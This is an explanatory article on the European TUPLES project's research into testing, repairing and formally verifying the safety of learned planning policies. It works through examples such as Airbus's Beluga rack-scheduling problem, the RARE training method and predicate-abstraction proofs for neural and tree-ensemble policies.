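# TUPLES research on robust and safe planning and scheduling with learning

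## The TUPLES project and what it means by safe and robust

TUPLES (Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations) was a European research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025. It aimed to build planning and scheduling software that people would have good reason to trust. In artificial intelligence, planning means working out which actions to take, and in what order, to get from a starting situation to a goal. Scheduling means deciding when each task happens and which people, machines or vehicles carry it out. Much of the project's work dealt with systems that make some decisions using machine learning rather than rules written by people.

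### Why combine models with learning

In the older, symbolic approach, a person writes an explicit model of the variables that describe a situation, the conditions under which each action is possible, the effects of each action, and the constraints on any solution. A search algorithm or constraint solver then looks for a plan that fits the model. A learned system, usually a neural network or a collection of decision trees, gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error in a simulator.

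ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute that coordinated the project, criticised both model-based and data-driven methods in its launch announcement, *TUPLES* (2022). It said that model-based methods are too inefficient and adapt badly to situations that nobody modelled, while data-driven methods lack transparency, robustness and safety guarantees. Gordini and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness of AI in Planning and Scheduling*, add that symbolic systems have well-established techniques for checking their behaviour, and they class hybrid systems as risky, along with purely data-driven ones. So adding a learned component to a symbolic planner does not extend the planner's guarantees to the whole system, and these must be established again.

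TUPLES hoped to combine the scalability and modelling power of learning with the trustworthy properties of symbolic methods, according to the project description in *Building trustworthy AI for planning and scheduling* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In practice, the project combined them in several ways. A learned model can guide a search, predict the costs and demands that a solver uses, or choose the actions itself while symbolic methods check its choices. Most of the safety work concerns systems where the learned model chooses the actions.

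### The project in brief

The EU contributed €3,798,285, according to the University of Bologna. Pozzi (2024), in *From OR to Trustworthy AI*, counts eight partners: five universities and three companies. Toulouse coordinated the project, and the academic partners included Saarland University, KU Leuven and the University of Bologna. The companies were Airbus, the Italian decision-support firm Optit and the Dutch football-analytics firm SciSports. These companies provided the use cases, which were aircraft manufacturing, diverting a flight in an emergency, managing a football squad, collecting waste and running energy plants. The project's main topics were robustness, safety and explaining plans to the people who use them.

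AIODP's *The TUPLES project published 68 publications on Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling* (2026) reports that more than 50 of the 68 appeared in leading AI conferences and journals. European projects measure how close their results are to practical use in technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has proved itself in real operation. At TRL 4 a technology works in the laboratory. TRL 5 and 6 require an environment that resembles the intended one, and TRL 7 requires a prototype running in the operational setting. The project's final report summary on CORDIS puts most of the technologies at TRL 4 and some demonstrators at TRL 5 to 7. Only the platform built for a public competition, which is a tool for comparing planners, reached TRL 7 to 8.

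### The Beluga problem

One use case that recurs throughout the safety work comes from Airbus, which flies large aircraft parts to an assembly site in Beluga transport planes. Each part travels on a frame called a jig. According to plaans' code repository *Experiments with the Beluga planning domain*, the ground crew must unload the jigs in the order in which they sit in the plane, but the production lines need them in their own order. Racks between the two sides store the jigs until they are needed. Departing planes must also take back empty jigs of particular types, which need rack space too.

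WASP, a Swedish AI research programme whose team won part of the project's Beluga competition, describes the racks as queues that workers can load and unload from either end. To remove a jig from the middle, they must first move the jigs on one side of it. Flights and production demand are also uncertain. According to Pozzi, two or three teams plan all this by hand and keep large amounts of rack space free as a buffer; the project wanted software that could produce or update a plan for three to four weeks of operation in 15 minutes.

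For safety work, the researchers used an abstract version of the problem in which a state is unsafe when all racks are full. The racks are then jammed, with no room for the next part or for rearranging the parts already there.

A much smaller example, invented here, illustrates the definitions. Three racks can hold one part each. A plane brings parts A, B and C, which come off in that order, and every part must go into a rack before it can go to the factory. At each step the controller can unload the next part into a free rack, send the requested part from its rack to the factory, or wait. The racks start empty, and the situation is unsafe when all three are full.

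### Policies and their outcomes

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state the system can be in. For example, "unload whenever a rack is free" becomes a policy once it also specifies what to do when no rack is free or the plane is empty. A learned policy usually relies on a trained function $Q(s,a)$ that rates each action $a$ in state $s$, and it picks the action with the highest rating, $\pi(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. Some versions compare only the actions that are possible in $s$, so the policy never picks "unload" when the plane is empty.

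The scoring function can be a neural network or a tree ensemble. A decision tree compares variables with thresholds, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many such trees; random forests and gradient-boosted trees are familiar examples. In a policy, each action has its own ensemble, and the policy chooses the action with the largest sum. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs, which is useful for proving properties of the policy.

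Training usually takes place in a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high expected reward, normally discounted so that later rewards count for less. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical set-up as positive rewards for goal states and large negative ones for unsafe states. This set-up trades safety off against other rewards, so it does not guarantee a safe policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for delivery and −100 for full racks. A policy that fills the racks in one run out of a thousand loses only about 0.1 in expected reward. If the careful alternative is slow enough to lose more than that through discounting, training will favour the risky policy.

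Much of the project's safety work therefore drops the probabilities and keeps only the list of what can happen. This is called non-determinism. An action may have several possible outcomes, and there may be several possible starting states. $T(s,a)$ is then a non-empty set of possible next states. For example, sending a part might succeed, or the trailer might break down and leave the part in its rack. A policy has to cope with every listed outcome, however improbable. This avoids having to estimate probabilities, but one far-fetched outcome in the model can rule out a sensible policy, and outcomes missing from the model are not considered.

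### What counts as safe

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, define a safety question by two conditions, one for the possible start states and one for the unsafe states. A proof of safety holds only for those start states, so changing them requires a new check. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, add the goal, which gives a reach-avoid property $(\phi_0,\phi_u,\mathcal{G})$ that specifies the start, unsafe and goal states. A policy is safe if no run under it from a start state enters an unsafe state without first passing through a goal state.

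The testing paper by Jain and colleagues writes the same idea as a value that is 1 for trouble and 0 for none:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } \phi_u\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state}\\ \max_{s'\in T(s,\pi(s))}V^{\pi}(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because of the maximum, $V^{\pi}(s)$ reflects the worst possible outcome. (Where a run can loop forever without harm, both 0 and 1 satisfy the third line, and the correct value is 0.) A policy is safe from $s$ if $V^{\pi}(s)=0$. The state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it, that is, if $\min_\pi V^{\pi}(s)=0$. A fault is an action choice that takes the system from a safe state to an unsafe one in at least one possible outcome. The policy is to blame because harm could be ruled out before the choice, but perhaps not afterwards.

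"Unsafe" can describe states that the specification forbids, or states that are harmless in themselves but from which no policy can guarantee avoiding the forbidden ones. A car that has not yet crashed but is heading for a wall too fast to brake in time is unsafe in the second sense. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, avoid the ambiguity by calling the forbidden states "fail states".

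In the three-rack example, suppose the factory needs A, then B, then C. A policy that unloads everything first fills all three racks, so it is unsafe. A policy that sends each part on as soon as it is in a rack never occupies more than one rack, so the start state is safe. The first policy therefore commits a fault, which is unloading C. Unloading A and B was not a fault, because with two racks occupied the controller could still send A and make room. If a trailer can break down, the second policy tries again. It might retry forever, but the racks do not fill up in the meantime, so it remains safe by the definition.

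Suppose the factory now asks for C first. C comes off the plane last, so A and B are already in two of the racks and cannot leave before C does, and C has to take the third. Every policy that serves the request therefore fills the racks. The start state still counts as safe, because a policy that waits forever and unloads nothing never fills the racks, though it also delivers nothing. By the same logic, a policy that unloads C commits a fault, even though the delivery requires that step. The real remedy is a fourth rack or a different loading order.

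This follows from a deliberate choice in the testing framework of Jain and colleagues, where the goal matters only as a place where a run may safely end, on the grounds that training already pushes the policy towards it. That seems reasonable for a focused check, but it means a safety result is not very informative unless one also knows how often the policy reaches the goal.

### One decision and many

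Robustness is how well a decision holds up when inputs, forecasts or circumstances differ from those expected, but its specific meaning varies. In Pozzi's slides, it means stability against small changes in the input. For Beluga, the requirement in the same slides is a plan that stays feasible under disruptions with high probability, and for energy plants the concern is unknown future demand and prices. Safety also has more than one meaning. In the slides, it means avoiding the risk of injury or death, while in the technical papers it means avoiding any state the specification forbids, including states that injure nobody, such as full racks.

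A single decision, made at input $x$, is robust if the policy makes the same choice for every input whose numbers each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. This definition doesn't cover whether the choice is good or what follows from it. In the three-rack case, the policy that unloads everything is robust as long as a rack is free, because no small change in the input alters its choice, but it still leads to the jam. A decision can also be safe without being robust. For example, a policy might pick the left or the right rack depending on a millimetre in the measured length of a part, which may be safe because either rack will do.

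Checking a whole sequence of decisions is also much more work, because each action determines which states the policy reaches next, and every possible outcome adds another branch. With two outcomes per action, 20 steps already allow about a million different runs. According to ANITI, existing methods for verifying neural networks, in computer vision for example, looked only at isolated decisions, and the project meant to fill that gap. CORDIS's mid-term report, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, lists robustness checks on single predictions and the analysis of policies as separate lines of work, with the first providing building blocks for the second.

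### The main papers

Some of the papers on safety and robustness change how a policy is trained, for instance through safe reinforcement learning. Others test a finished policy for bad behaviour or try to prove properties of a learned model. A last group concerns the predictions and constraints that decisions are based on. Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to, and constraint acquisition learns a problem's constraints by questioning a user. The papers below come from the publication list in CORDIS's *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations*, plus the follow-up by Schmalz and Jain, which appeared after the project ended. ICAPS is the main planning conference and CP the one for constraint programming, while AAAI, ECAI, ICML and NeurIPS cover AI and machine learning more broadly.

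| Acts in | Authors | Subject | Venue and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Gros, Müller, Höller, Wolf | Safe reinforcement learning with evaluation stages | ICAPS workshop 2024 |
| Training | Eisenhut, Fišer, Valera, Hoffmann | Policy testing during training | ICAPS 2025 |
| Testing and repair | Eisenhut, Torralba, Christakis, Hoffmann | Automatic test oracles | ICAPS 2023 |
| Testing and repair | Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues | Search biases for finding bad behaviour | ICAPS 2024 |
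| Testing and repair | Jain and colleagues | Safety testing and fault analysis | ECAI 2025 |
| Testing and repair | Schmalz and Jain | Deciding whether a state is safe | ICAPS 2026 |
| Proof | Vinzent and colleagues | Safety of neural policies | AAAI 2023 |
| Proof | Devos, Cascioli, Davis | Robustness of multi-class tree ensembles | AAAI 2024 |
| Proof | Jain and colleagues | Safety of tree-ensemble policies | ECAI 2024 |
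| Proof | Francobaldi, Lombardi | Neural networks built for verification | AAAI 2025 |
| Uncertainty and constraints | Tsouros, Berden, Guns | Guided constraint acquisition | CP 2023 |
| Uncertainty and constraints | Silvestri, Berden and colleagues | Wider use of decision-focused learning | ICML workshop 2023 |
| Uncertainty and constraints | Tsouros, Berden, Guns | Learning to ask better questions in constraint acquisition | AAAI 2024 |
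| Uncertainty and constraints | Mandi, Foschini and colleagues | Predicting action costs for planning | ECAI 2024 |
| Uncertainty and constraints | Silvestri, De Filippo, Lombardi, Milano | Multi-stage optimisation under uncertainty | Knowledge-Based Systems 2024 |

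## Training, testing and repairing learned policies

Reinforcement learning struggles with safety problems partly because informative rewards are rare. A simulated car that has to cross a maze without touching a wall gets a reward only when it finishes or crashes, and early in training it nearly always crashes. If every training run also begins at the starting line, the policy gets very little practice in the distant corners where it will later fail.

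*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called RARE. It pauses training at intervals, measures how well the current policy performs from many different states, and concentrates further training on the states where the policy seems to have the most room to improve.

### Practising where the policy can improve

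RARE alternates learning stages with evaluation stages. In a learning stage, the program starts the simulator from either one of the problem's real start states or an archived state that an earlier run visited. The policy runs from there, with some random actions mixed in, and a standard algorithm, deep Q-learning, uses the results to update the neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$. The program then adds some of the visited states to the archive. One rule selects states where the network's value estimates jump suddenly between one step and the next, since such jumps suggest that the estimates are poor. An alternative rule selects states unlike those seen so far.

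An evaluation stage first thins the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another. It then scores each of them, along with every start state, by deep statistical model checking (DSMC). Once the policy is fixed, only chance can vary, so DSMC simulates many runs from a state and takes the average. It uses enough runs to ensure that

$$P(\text{error}>\varepsilon)<\kappa,$$

where the error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. For the probability of reaching the goal, Gros and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 during training and 0.01 for the final measurement. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, about 740 runs per state are enough for the looser setting and about 18,400 for the tighter one. The bound covers sampling error only. If the simulator has the wrong probability for a skid, DSMC will give a precise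 estimate of the wrong quantity.

A low score would be a poor guide to where to practise, because some states are bad under any policy. RARE therefore estimates the regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best one:

$$\hat R(s)=E_{\text{best}}(s)-E_{\pi}(s)$$

Here $E_{\pi}(s)$ is the current policy's score from $s$, and $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best score that earlier evaluations recorded for any state close to $s$. Scores run from 0 to 1, and $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is 1 if there is no earlier score nearby. Suppose the policy gets out of a narrow alley with probability 0.40, and its best earlier score there was 0.42. From an open corner it succeeds with probability 0.70, and its best earlier score was 0.95. The regret is 0.02 for the alley and 0.25 for the corner, so the corner gets more practice even though the alley is more dangerous.

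This estimate can mislead. If no version of the policy has ever done well in the alley, the estimated regret there is small even when a much better route exists. "Close" also means straight-line distance between the numbers that describe two states, so two driving states can count as close even when one extra unit of speed leaves the car unable to brake in time.

RARE has two variants. RARE-ID starts more practice runs in high-regret states. RARE-PR divides its starts evenly between real start states and the archive, but reuses experience from high-regret starts more often when it updates the network. Both put most weight on the real start states while the policy still does badly from them, and shift towards the archive as the policy improves.

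Gros and colleagues tested RARE on two problems. In Racetrack, a car on a grid must reach a finish line without hitting a wall, and each attempt to change speed fails with probability 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the map. On the example map, the policy reached the goal with probability 0.50 when trained with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE. Go-Explore is an earlier method that also restarts from archived states but favours the ones it has seen least. Both RARE variants beat the alternatives on two harder maps, Maze and Hansen-bigger, but there was little gain on the River map. In MiniGrid, an agent has to open a door and dodge randomly moving obstacles. Deep Q-learning never found the goal, but Go-Explore did, and RARE performed clearly better than Go-Explore.

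The averages exclude training runs that never found the goal, so they show how well successful runs perform but give little information about how often training succeeds. A separate experiment supports the use of regret. On a maze with a difficult alley, a version that practised wherever scores were low spent too much time in the alley and ended with a worse policy.

Gros and colleagues call their approach "risk-confronting" exploration. Earlier methods of this type keep the learner away from danger during training, which requires a way to recognise danger in advance, and a learned recogniser may wrongly close off harmless areas. RARE needs no recogniser because it returns to the places where the policy currently fails. Returning to them makes sense in a simulator, where a crash does no damage and the program can restore any state, but hardly on a real road. RARE produces a better policy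 with an estimated success rate, but on the illustrative map about a quarter of the runs still did not reach the goal.

### Finding failures that the policy could have avoided

A failure rate does not show which decisions were bad, or whether any were. In *Debugging a Policy* (2022), Marcel Steinmetz and colleagues argued that a failure counts as a bug only if some other policy would have done better. Jain and colleagues apply this idea to safety in non-deterministic models, where they define a bug as a state from which the learned policy is unsafe although a safe policy exists.

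A bug can occur well before the policy's mistake. If a car accelerates towards a wall, its state at the corner it turned 27 steps earlier is also a bug, because the policy was already going to crash from there. In the three-rack example, the starting state with empty racks is a bug for the policy that unloads everything, but the fault is the later decision to unload C.

The testing pipeline has three steps:

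1. **Fuzzing** looks for unsafe runs. It follows the policy from a random start state and, whenever an action has several possible outcomes, favours those that seem closest to an unsafe state. If "unsafe" means at least three full racks, a state with one full rack is at distance 2. When several outcomes look equally close, the fuzzer can look further ahead.
2. **A test oracle** takes states from an unsafe run and searches for an alternative policy that would have been safe. If it finds one, the state is a bug.
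3. **Fault analysis** works backwards along the run to find each action that led from a safe state to a possible unsafe one. It saves what it learns about each state, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work.

The benchmarks included Beluga, block-stacking and sliding-tile puzzles, four control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, and new problems in which a truck carries packages along a line and must not overshoot the ends. For the problems that needed new policies, the researchers chose the best-performing unsafe neural network. The results therefore show how well the tests work, not how often training produces unsafe policies.

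Jain and colleagues ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times per problem instance. Favouring dangerous outcomes found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random. Unlimited lookahead found the most but was by far the slowest. How the fuzzer chose outcomes made no difference in the control problems, where every action has only one outcome. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem, no version found an unsafe run.

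The best oracle overall was a search algorithm called TarjanSafe. It tries an action, checks every possible outcome, and moves on to another action if any outcome is unsafe. If the search returns to a state it is still examining, it treats the loop as provisionally safe, because a policy may repeat the loop forever without harm. It uses Tarjan's algorithm, a classic method for finding groups of states that can all reach one another, to determine when that label can be made final. TarjanSafe settled almost all test states in a fraction of a second.

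Jain and colleagues also tried limiting how often the alternative policy may depart from the learned one. If a single departure is enough to confirm a bug, the bug is easy to describe and perhaps easy to fix. But with the limit they confirmed bugs no faster and missed many of them, because a departure inside a loop counts against the limit each time the loop repeats.

Fault analysis is harder because it requires proving that one of the outcomes leaves no safe policy. But with TarjanSafe, it found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. An unsafe run may have no fault if harm was already unavoidable at the start.

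### The worst case for TarjanSafe

Schmalz and Jain proved that TarjanSafe's running time can grow exponentially with the number of states on problems with certain structures. Their example is a chain of layers in which each action may lead to either of two states in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. Every state is safe, but because all the states belong to one loop, TarjanSafe cannot confirm that any of them is safe until it has finished with the first. Until then, it explores a state again each time it reaches it by another route. A chain with 30 layers has only 62 states but over a billion routes.

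An alternative is to start from the forbidden states and work backwards to find every state that cannot avoid them. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions, but the benchmarks have so many forbidden states that the method ran out of memory while listing them. A compressed representation of the set also soon grew too large.

The replacement, iPI (improved policy iteration), works forwards from a candidate policy. It follows the policy through all its possible outcomes, marks any state where every action could lead to an unsafe state, and changes the policy to avoid the marked states. If a complete pass meets no unsafe state, the policy is safe. Otherwise iPI keeps the marks and starts another pass, unless it has marked the starting state. Each pass expands each state at most once, and each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so the worst-case running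 time is $O(bmn)$, where $n$ is the number of states, $m$ the number of actions counted over all states, and $b$ the largest number of outcomes of any action.

On larger versions of the earlier benchmarks, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast, and iPI settled almost every case within a second. They differed on a new problem based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must keep flying past obstacles forever. iPI scaled exponentially better there at confirming that states are safe. It had no real advantage on unsafe states, because either algorithm can stop before it has tried every route. Using the learned policy to decide which actions to try first took more time than it saved. These results do not affect the verdicts in the 2025 experiments, since TarjanSafe is correct when it finishes.

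### Using tests to choose and train policies

Testing can also help to decide which version of a policy to keep. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) trained neural policies on small planning tasks, saved 240 versions and compared ways of choosing one for larger tasks. These tasks have no random outcomes, and a bug is a state from which the policy misses the goal or takes a worse route than necessary. Choosing by performance on the training tasks worked badly. In Spanner, one of the ten domains, the policy chosen this way solved 6 of 84 new tasks on average. Choosing by tests for bugs on separate validation tasks raised this to 73, and choosing by the number of validation tasks solved raised it to about 82. Across all the domains, these two methods did about equally well, and the tests for bugs mainly helped to pick policies with fewer bugs. Using test results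 during training to decide which version to train further sometimes helped when there was little training time, but rarely otherwise.

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025) describes a more direct approach, similar to RARE, that uses the bugs found in testing as extra starting points for training. Across six 2D games, this often reduced the number of bugs while keeping a similar expected reward. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026), Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann find bugs by checking whether versions of the policy saved during training, alone or in combination, do better than the final one.

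The project also used policy testing in its Airbus demonstrator for diverting flights. According to CORDIS, the demonstrator computes routes by combining reinforcement learning with A*, a standard search algorithm, and explains the conflicts between fuel, time, cost and safety.

### Repairing a tree ensemble

More training may not remove a fault, and it may create new ones. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues instead edit the policy directly. Their policies are tree ensembles, which they trained to imitate the neural policies from the testing experiments. Each ensemble starts with 20 trees, and any state activates one leaf in each tree, so only 20 leaves determine the policy's action in a faulty state.

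Suppose those leaves give "unload" a total of 5.0 and "send" 4.6, and unloading is a fault. The repair adjusts the numbers until some other action scores higher than "unload". For a set $F$ of faults $(s_i,a_i)$, it solves

$$\min_{\nu'}\lVert \nu'-\nu\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{l\in L(s_i)}\nu'_{l,a_i}<\max_{a\ne a_i}\sum_{l\in L(s_i)}\nu'_{l,a}\quad\text{for all }(s_i,a_i)\in F$$

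where $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are the old and new leaf values, $L(s_i)$ is the set of leaves that $s_i$ activates, and $a$ ranges over the actions possible in $s_i$. In words, the repair makes the smallest total change that removes every known fault. Sometimes no change will do. Two faulty states may activate the same leaves, for example, and between them rule out every available action. The method then adds a tree that separates the two states, with all its values at zero, and tries again.

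The condition does not require the new action to be safe. If that action is another fault, a later round of fuzzing and fault analysis can find it and add it to the list. When no new faults turn up, a verifier tries to prove that the policy is safe, and any unsafe run it finds goes back into the loop. Cascioli and colleagues prove that this process ends with a safe policy if the number of states is finite, a safe policy exists for every start state, and time and memory are unlimited.

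They measured the results on up to 10,000 start states. Except in five small problems, the loop had not used these states for debugging. The table covers some of the 21 instances in the paper's main results. It shows the share of start states from which the policy was unsafe and the share of simulated runs that reached the goal.

| Problem | Unsafe start states, before → after | Runs reaching the goal, before → after | Proved safe? |
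|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, 4 jigs | 100% → 0% | 85.0% → 100% | Yes |
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | Yes |
| Beluga, 6 jigs | 98.7% → no result | 86.1% → no result | No |
| Blocksworld, first version | 1.1% → 0% | 92.0% → 77.7% | Yes |
| Blocksworld, second version | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | No |
| One-way line, large | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | No |
| Two-way line, large | 80.9% → 0.3% | 0% → 0% | No |
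| Two-way line, small and icy | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | Yes |
| Follow Car | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% | No |

Unsafe behaviour fell in every instance that finished, except an icy one-way line on which no policy can be safe. Six of the 21 policies were eventually proved safe. Finding no unsafe behaviour without a proof is weaker evidence because it covers only the sampled start states. Where checking every reachable state would have taken too much computation, the researchers simulated 100 runs from each start state.

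The repairs also helped with faults that were not on the list, because each leaf covers a region of similar states. For comparison, Cascioli and colleagues added trees that penalise the same faulty decisions only in the exact states where they occurred. With those trees, the policy was still unsafe from 79.1% of start states in Beluga with four jigs.

Repaired policies were usually at least as likely to reach the goal as before, since a run that ends in a jam does not reach it. Blocksworld is the main exception, because the repairs there made the policy loop. The paper calls Blocksworld the only exception, but its figures also show a smaller drop on the icy two-way line. A policy that never reached the goal before repair, as on the large two-way line, may become much safer and still fail to reach it.

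CORDIS presents the provably safe Beluga policies as a result of the project. The proofs cover the abstract version of the problem with four and five jigs. With four jigs, the loop found 203 faults, and the solver needed 25 seconds in total to repair them. With five, the loop found 2,574 faults, added 19 trees to the original 20 and needed 45 hours of solver time. With six, it had found 6,196 faults when the solver ran out of time.

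In most other problems, verification took far longer than repair and often hit its 12-hour limit. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) has since introduced a faster verifier. Fuzzing without verification usually gave equally good results. On the small icy two-way line, however, fuzzing stopped finding faults while the policy was still unsafe from 29.3% of start states. The verifier found an unsafe run that fuzzing had missed, and further repairs reduced that share to zero.

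## Proving that a learned policy is safe

A proof of safety has to cover every run from every start state, while fuzzing only samples runs. Listing all the reachable states is rarely practical. In the experiments of *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), listing them worked on a small racetrack but ran out of memory on everything else. That paper introduced policy predicate abstraction (PPA), which groups states and reasons about each group as a whole.

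### How PPA works

PPA groups states by yes/no conditions, called predicates, such as "at least two racks are full". States that give the same answer to every predicate belong to the same group, so $k$ predicates produce at most $2^k$ groups. For any two groups $A$ and $B$ and any action $a$, PPA then asks a solver whether the policy can move from one to the other:

$$\exists\, s\in A,\ s'\in B:\quad s\models g,\quad s'=u(s),\quad \pi(s)=a$$

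Here $g$ is the condition under which the action is possible and $u$ is its effect. If an action has several outcomes, PPA queries the solver for each one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints together, PPA draws an arrow from $A$ to $B$. PPA follows the arrows from the groups that contain start states to check whether they lead to a group that contains an unsafe state.

Ordinary predicate abstraction, an older method for checking software, leaves out the condition $\pi(s)=a$ and so draws arrows for actions that the policy would never choose. Including the policy makes each query harder because the solver has to account for the neural network. The networks in these experiments use ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0,x)$, so each neuron adds a choice between two cases. Two hidden layers of 64 neurons each give up to $2^{128}$ combinations.

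Marabou, a solver for such networks, can rule out many combinations at once. But it treats whole numbers as real numbers, so it might return a state with one and a half full racks. PPA then splits the query into "at most one" and "at least two" and tries again.

If no path of arrows leads from a start group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. Every step of a real run is an example of the kind the solver looks for, so it has a matching arrow, and any unsafe run would produce such a path. But finding such a path does not prove that the policy is unsafe. The path may be spurious, because the arrow into a group and the arrow out of it can depend on two different states in that group, with no run leading from the first to the second.

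### One refinement, with the racks

In a simpler version of the three-rack example, planes keep arriving and the factory accepts any stored part, so only the number $r$ of full racks matters. The learned policy unloads a part when $r=0$ and sends one to the factory when $r=1$. It also unloads when $r=2$, which never came up in training. The start state is $r=0$, and $r=3$ is unsafe.

The single predicate $r\ge 3$ gives two groups, "not full" and "full". The solver finds an arrow from the first to the second, because the policy unloads at $r=2$. The start state is also in the "not full" group, so PPA finds a one-step unsafe path. But unloading from the actual start state only gives $r=1$, so the path is spurious.

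To remove it, PPA computes the condition under which unloading leaves the racks full. Unloading adds one part, so the condition is $r+1\ge 3$, or $r\ge 2$. Adding this as a predicate gives the groups $\{0,1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$. There is still an arrow from $\{2\}$ to $\{3\}$, but there is none from $\{0,1\}$ to $\{2\}$, because the policy would have to unload at $r=1$, where it sends a part instead. No unsafe path is left, so the policy is safe from $r=0$, although it would jam the racks if it started with two of them full.

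In the 2022 version, a person had to supply the predicates. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, criticised this requirement as a lot of extra work. The choice of predicates also greatly affects running time. Too few predicates make each query cover a large and difficult region of inputs, while too many create a very large number of groups.

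Vinzent and colleagues automated this step in 2023 with counterexample-guided refinement. Their program starts with no predicates. Whenever it finds an unsafe path, it tries to replay the path from a real start state. If the replay succeeds, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise the program adds predicates and searches again.

A replay can fail because the actions cannot produce the path, as in the example above, or because the policy would not choose those actions. Suppose the policy also depends on how many parts are left on the plane. The replay reaches a state with two full racks and two parts left, where the policy sends a part. The arrow to "full" came from another state in the same group, with two full racks and one part left, where the policy unloads. The program separates the two states by adding the predicate "more than one part is left". Vinzent and colleagues call this witness splitting.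 They also tried isolating the replayed state from all others, which was often faster on easy problems but solved fewer of the hard ones.

The program replays only one concrete run per path, so it can overlook a real unsafe run that follows the same path from another start state. The method is still complete, meaning it always reaches the correct verdict with enough time. This is because each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, and the number of states is finite.

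### Results for neural policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 neural policies for block-stacking, sliding-tile and transport problems, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Witness splitting proved 14 policies safe, found six unsafe and left seven undecided. The proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. Progress usually stalled at around 80 predicates.

For comparison, they translated the same problems for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its algorithms. None proved any policy safe, although nuXmv was faster at finding an unsafe run for three of the six unsafe policies. One algorithm, bounded model checking, searches for unsafe runs of increasing length and needs a separate copy of the network for every step, whereas a PPA query involves one decision and so needs only one copy.

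The search order also made a large difference. The program first explores the groups that match the unsafe condition on the most predicates. Without this rule, it solved seven fewer problems.

### Extending the proof to tree ensembles

PPA works with any kind of policy for which a solver can answer the queries. In 2024, Jain and colleagues extended it to tree ensembles using Veritas, a solver designed for such models. Veritas searches for a box of inputs that all reach the same leaf in each tree and for which the chosen action scores higher than every other action.

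Veritas only accepts constraints that limit one variable at a time, such as $0\le r<3$. PPA also needs constraints that link variables, such as $r'=r+1$, where $r'$ is the number of full racks after unloading. Jain and colleagues encode these as extra trees that penalise any input that violates the constraint. The penalty is

$$\delta=\nu_{\min}-\nu_{\max}$$

where $\nu_{\min}$ and $\nu_{\max}$ are lower and upper bounds on the total score of any action. If scores lie between −2 and 8, the penalty is −10. Even an action with the highest possible score then falls to −2, so it cannot beat any other action, and Veritas will not return that input as a solution.

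In the rack example, $r$ and $r'$ each have four possible values, which gives 16 pairs. Only three satisfy $r'=r+1$, so the encoding needs 13 extra trees, one for each forbidden pair. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but the constraints in PPA usually involve only a few.

Real-valued variables can have infinitely many forbidden pairs, so Jain and colleagues use the thresholds already in the trees to divide the inputs into boxes. They then penalise the boxes in which no point satisfies the constraint. This loses nothing, because all the points in such a box receive the same scores. Further trees handle "either-or" constraints and penalise actions that are impossible in the current state.

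The experiments covered Blocksworld, Transport, Beluga and Turtlebot, in which a small robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Jain and colleagues trained the tree ensembles to imitate neural policies, using runs from 5,000 random start states in the first three problems and a million random situations for Turtlebot. In those three, they discarded any neural or tree policy that simulation had already shown to be unsafe. This may explain why PPA could prove policies safe even on the largest Beluga problem. The repair loop ran out of time on that problem, but it had started with unsafe policies. The limits were again 12 hours and 4 GB.

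Jain and colleagues compared Veritas with two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and Gurobi. Gurobi was about as fast on the smallest Blocksworld problems, but Veritas was at least ten times faster than both solvers on all the others. The tree ensembles usually matched the quality of their neural teachers, though less reliably in Beluga. PPA verified nearly all the ensembles faster than their teachers, often by orders of magnitude. Some ensembles took seconds to verify, while verification of their teachers had not finished after 12 hours. In one Transport problem, however, the neural policy was faster to verify.

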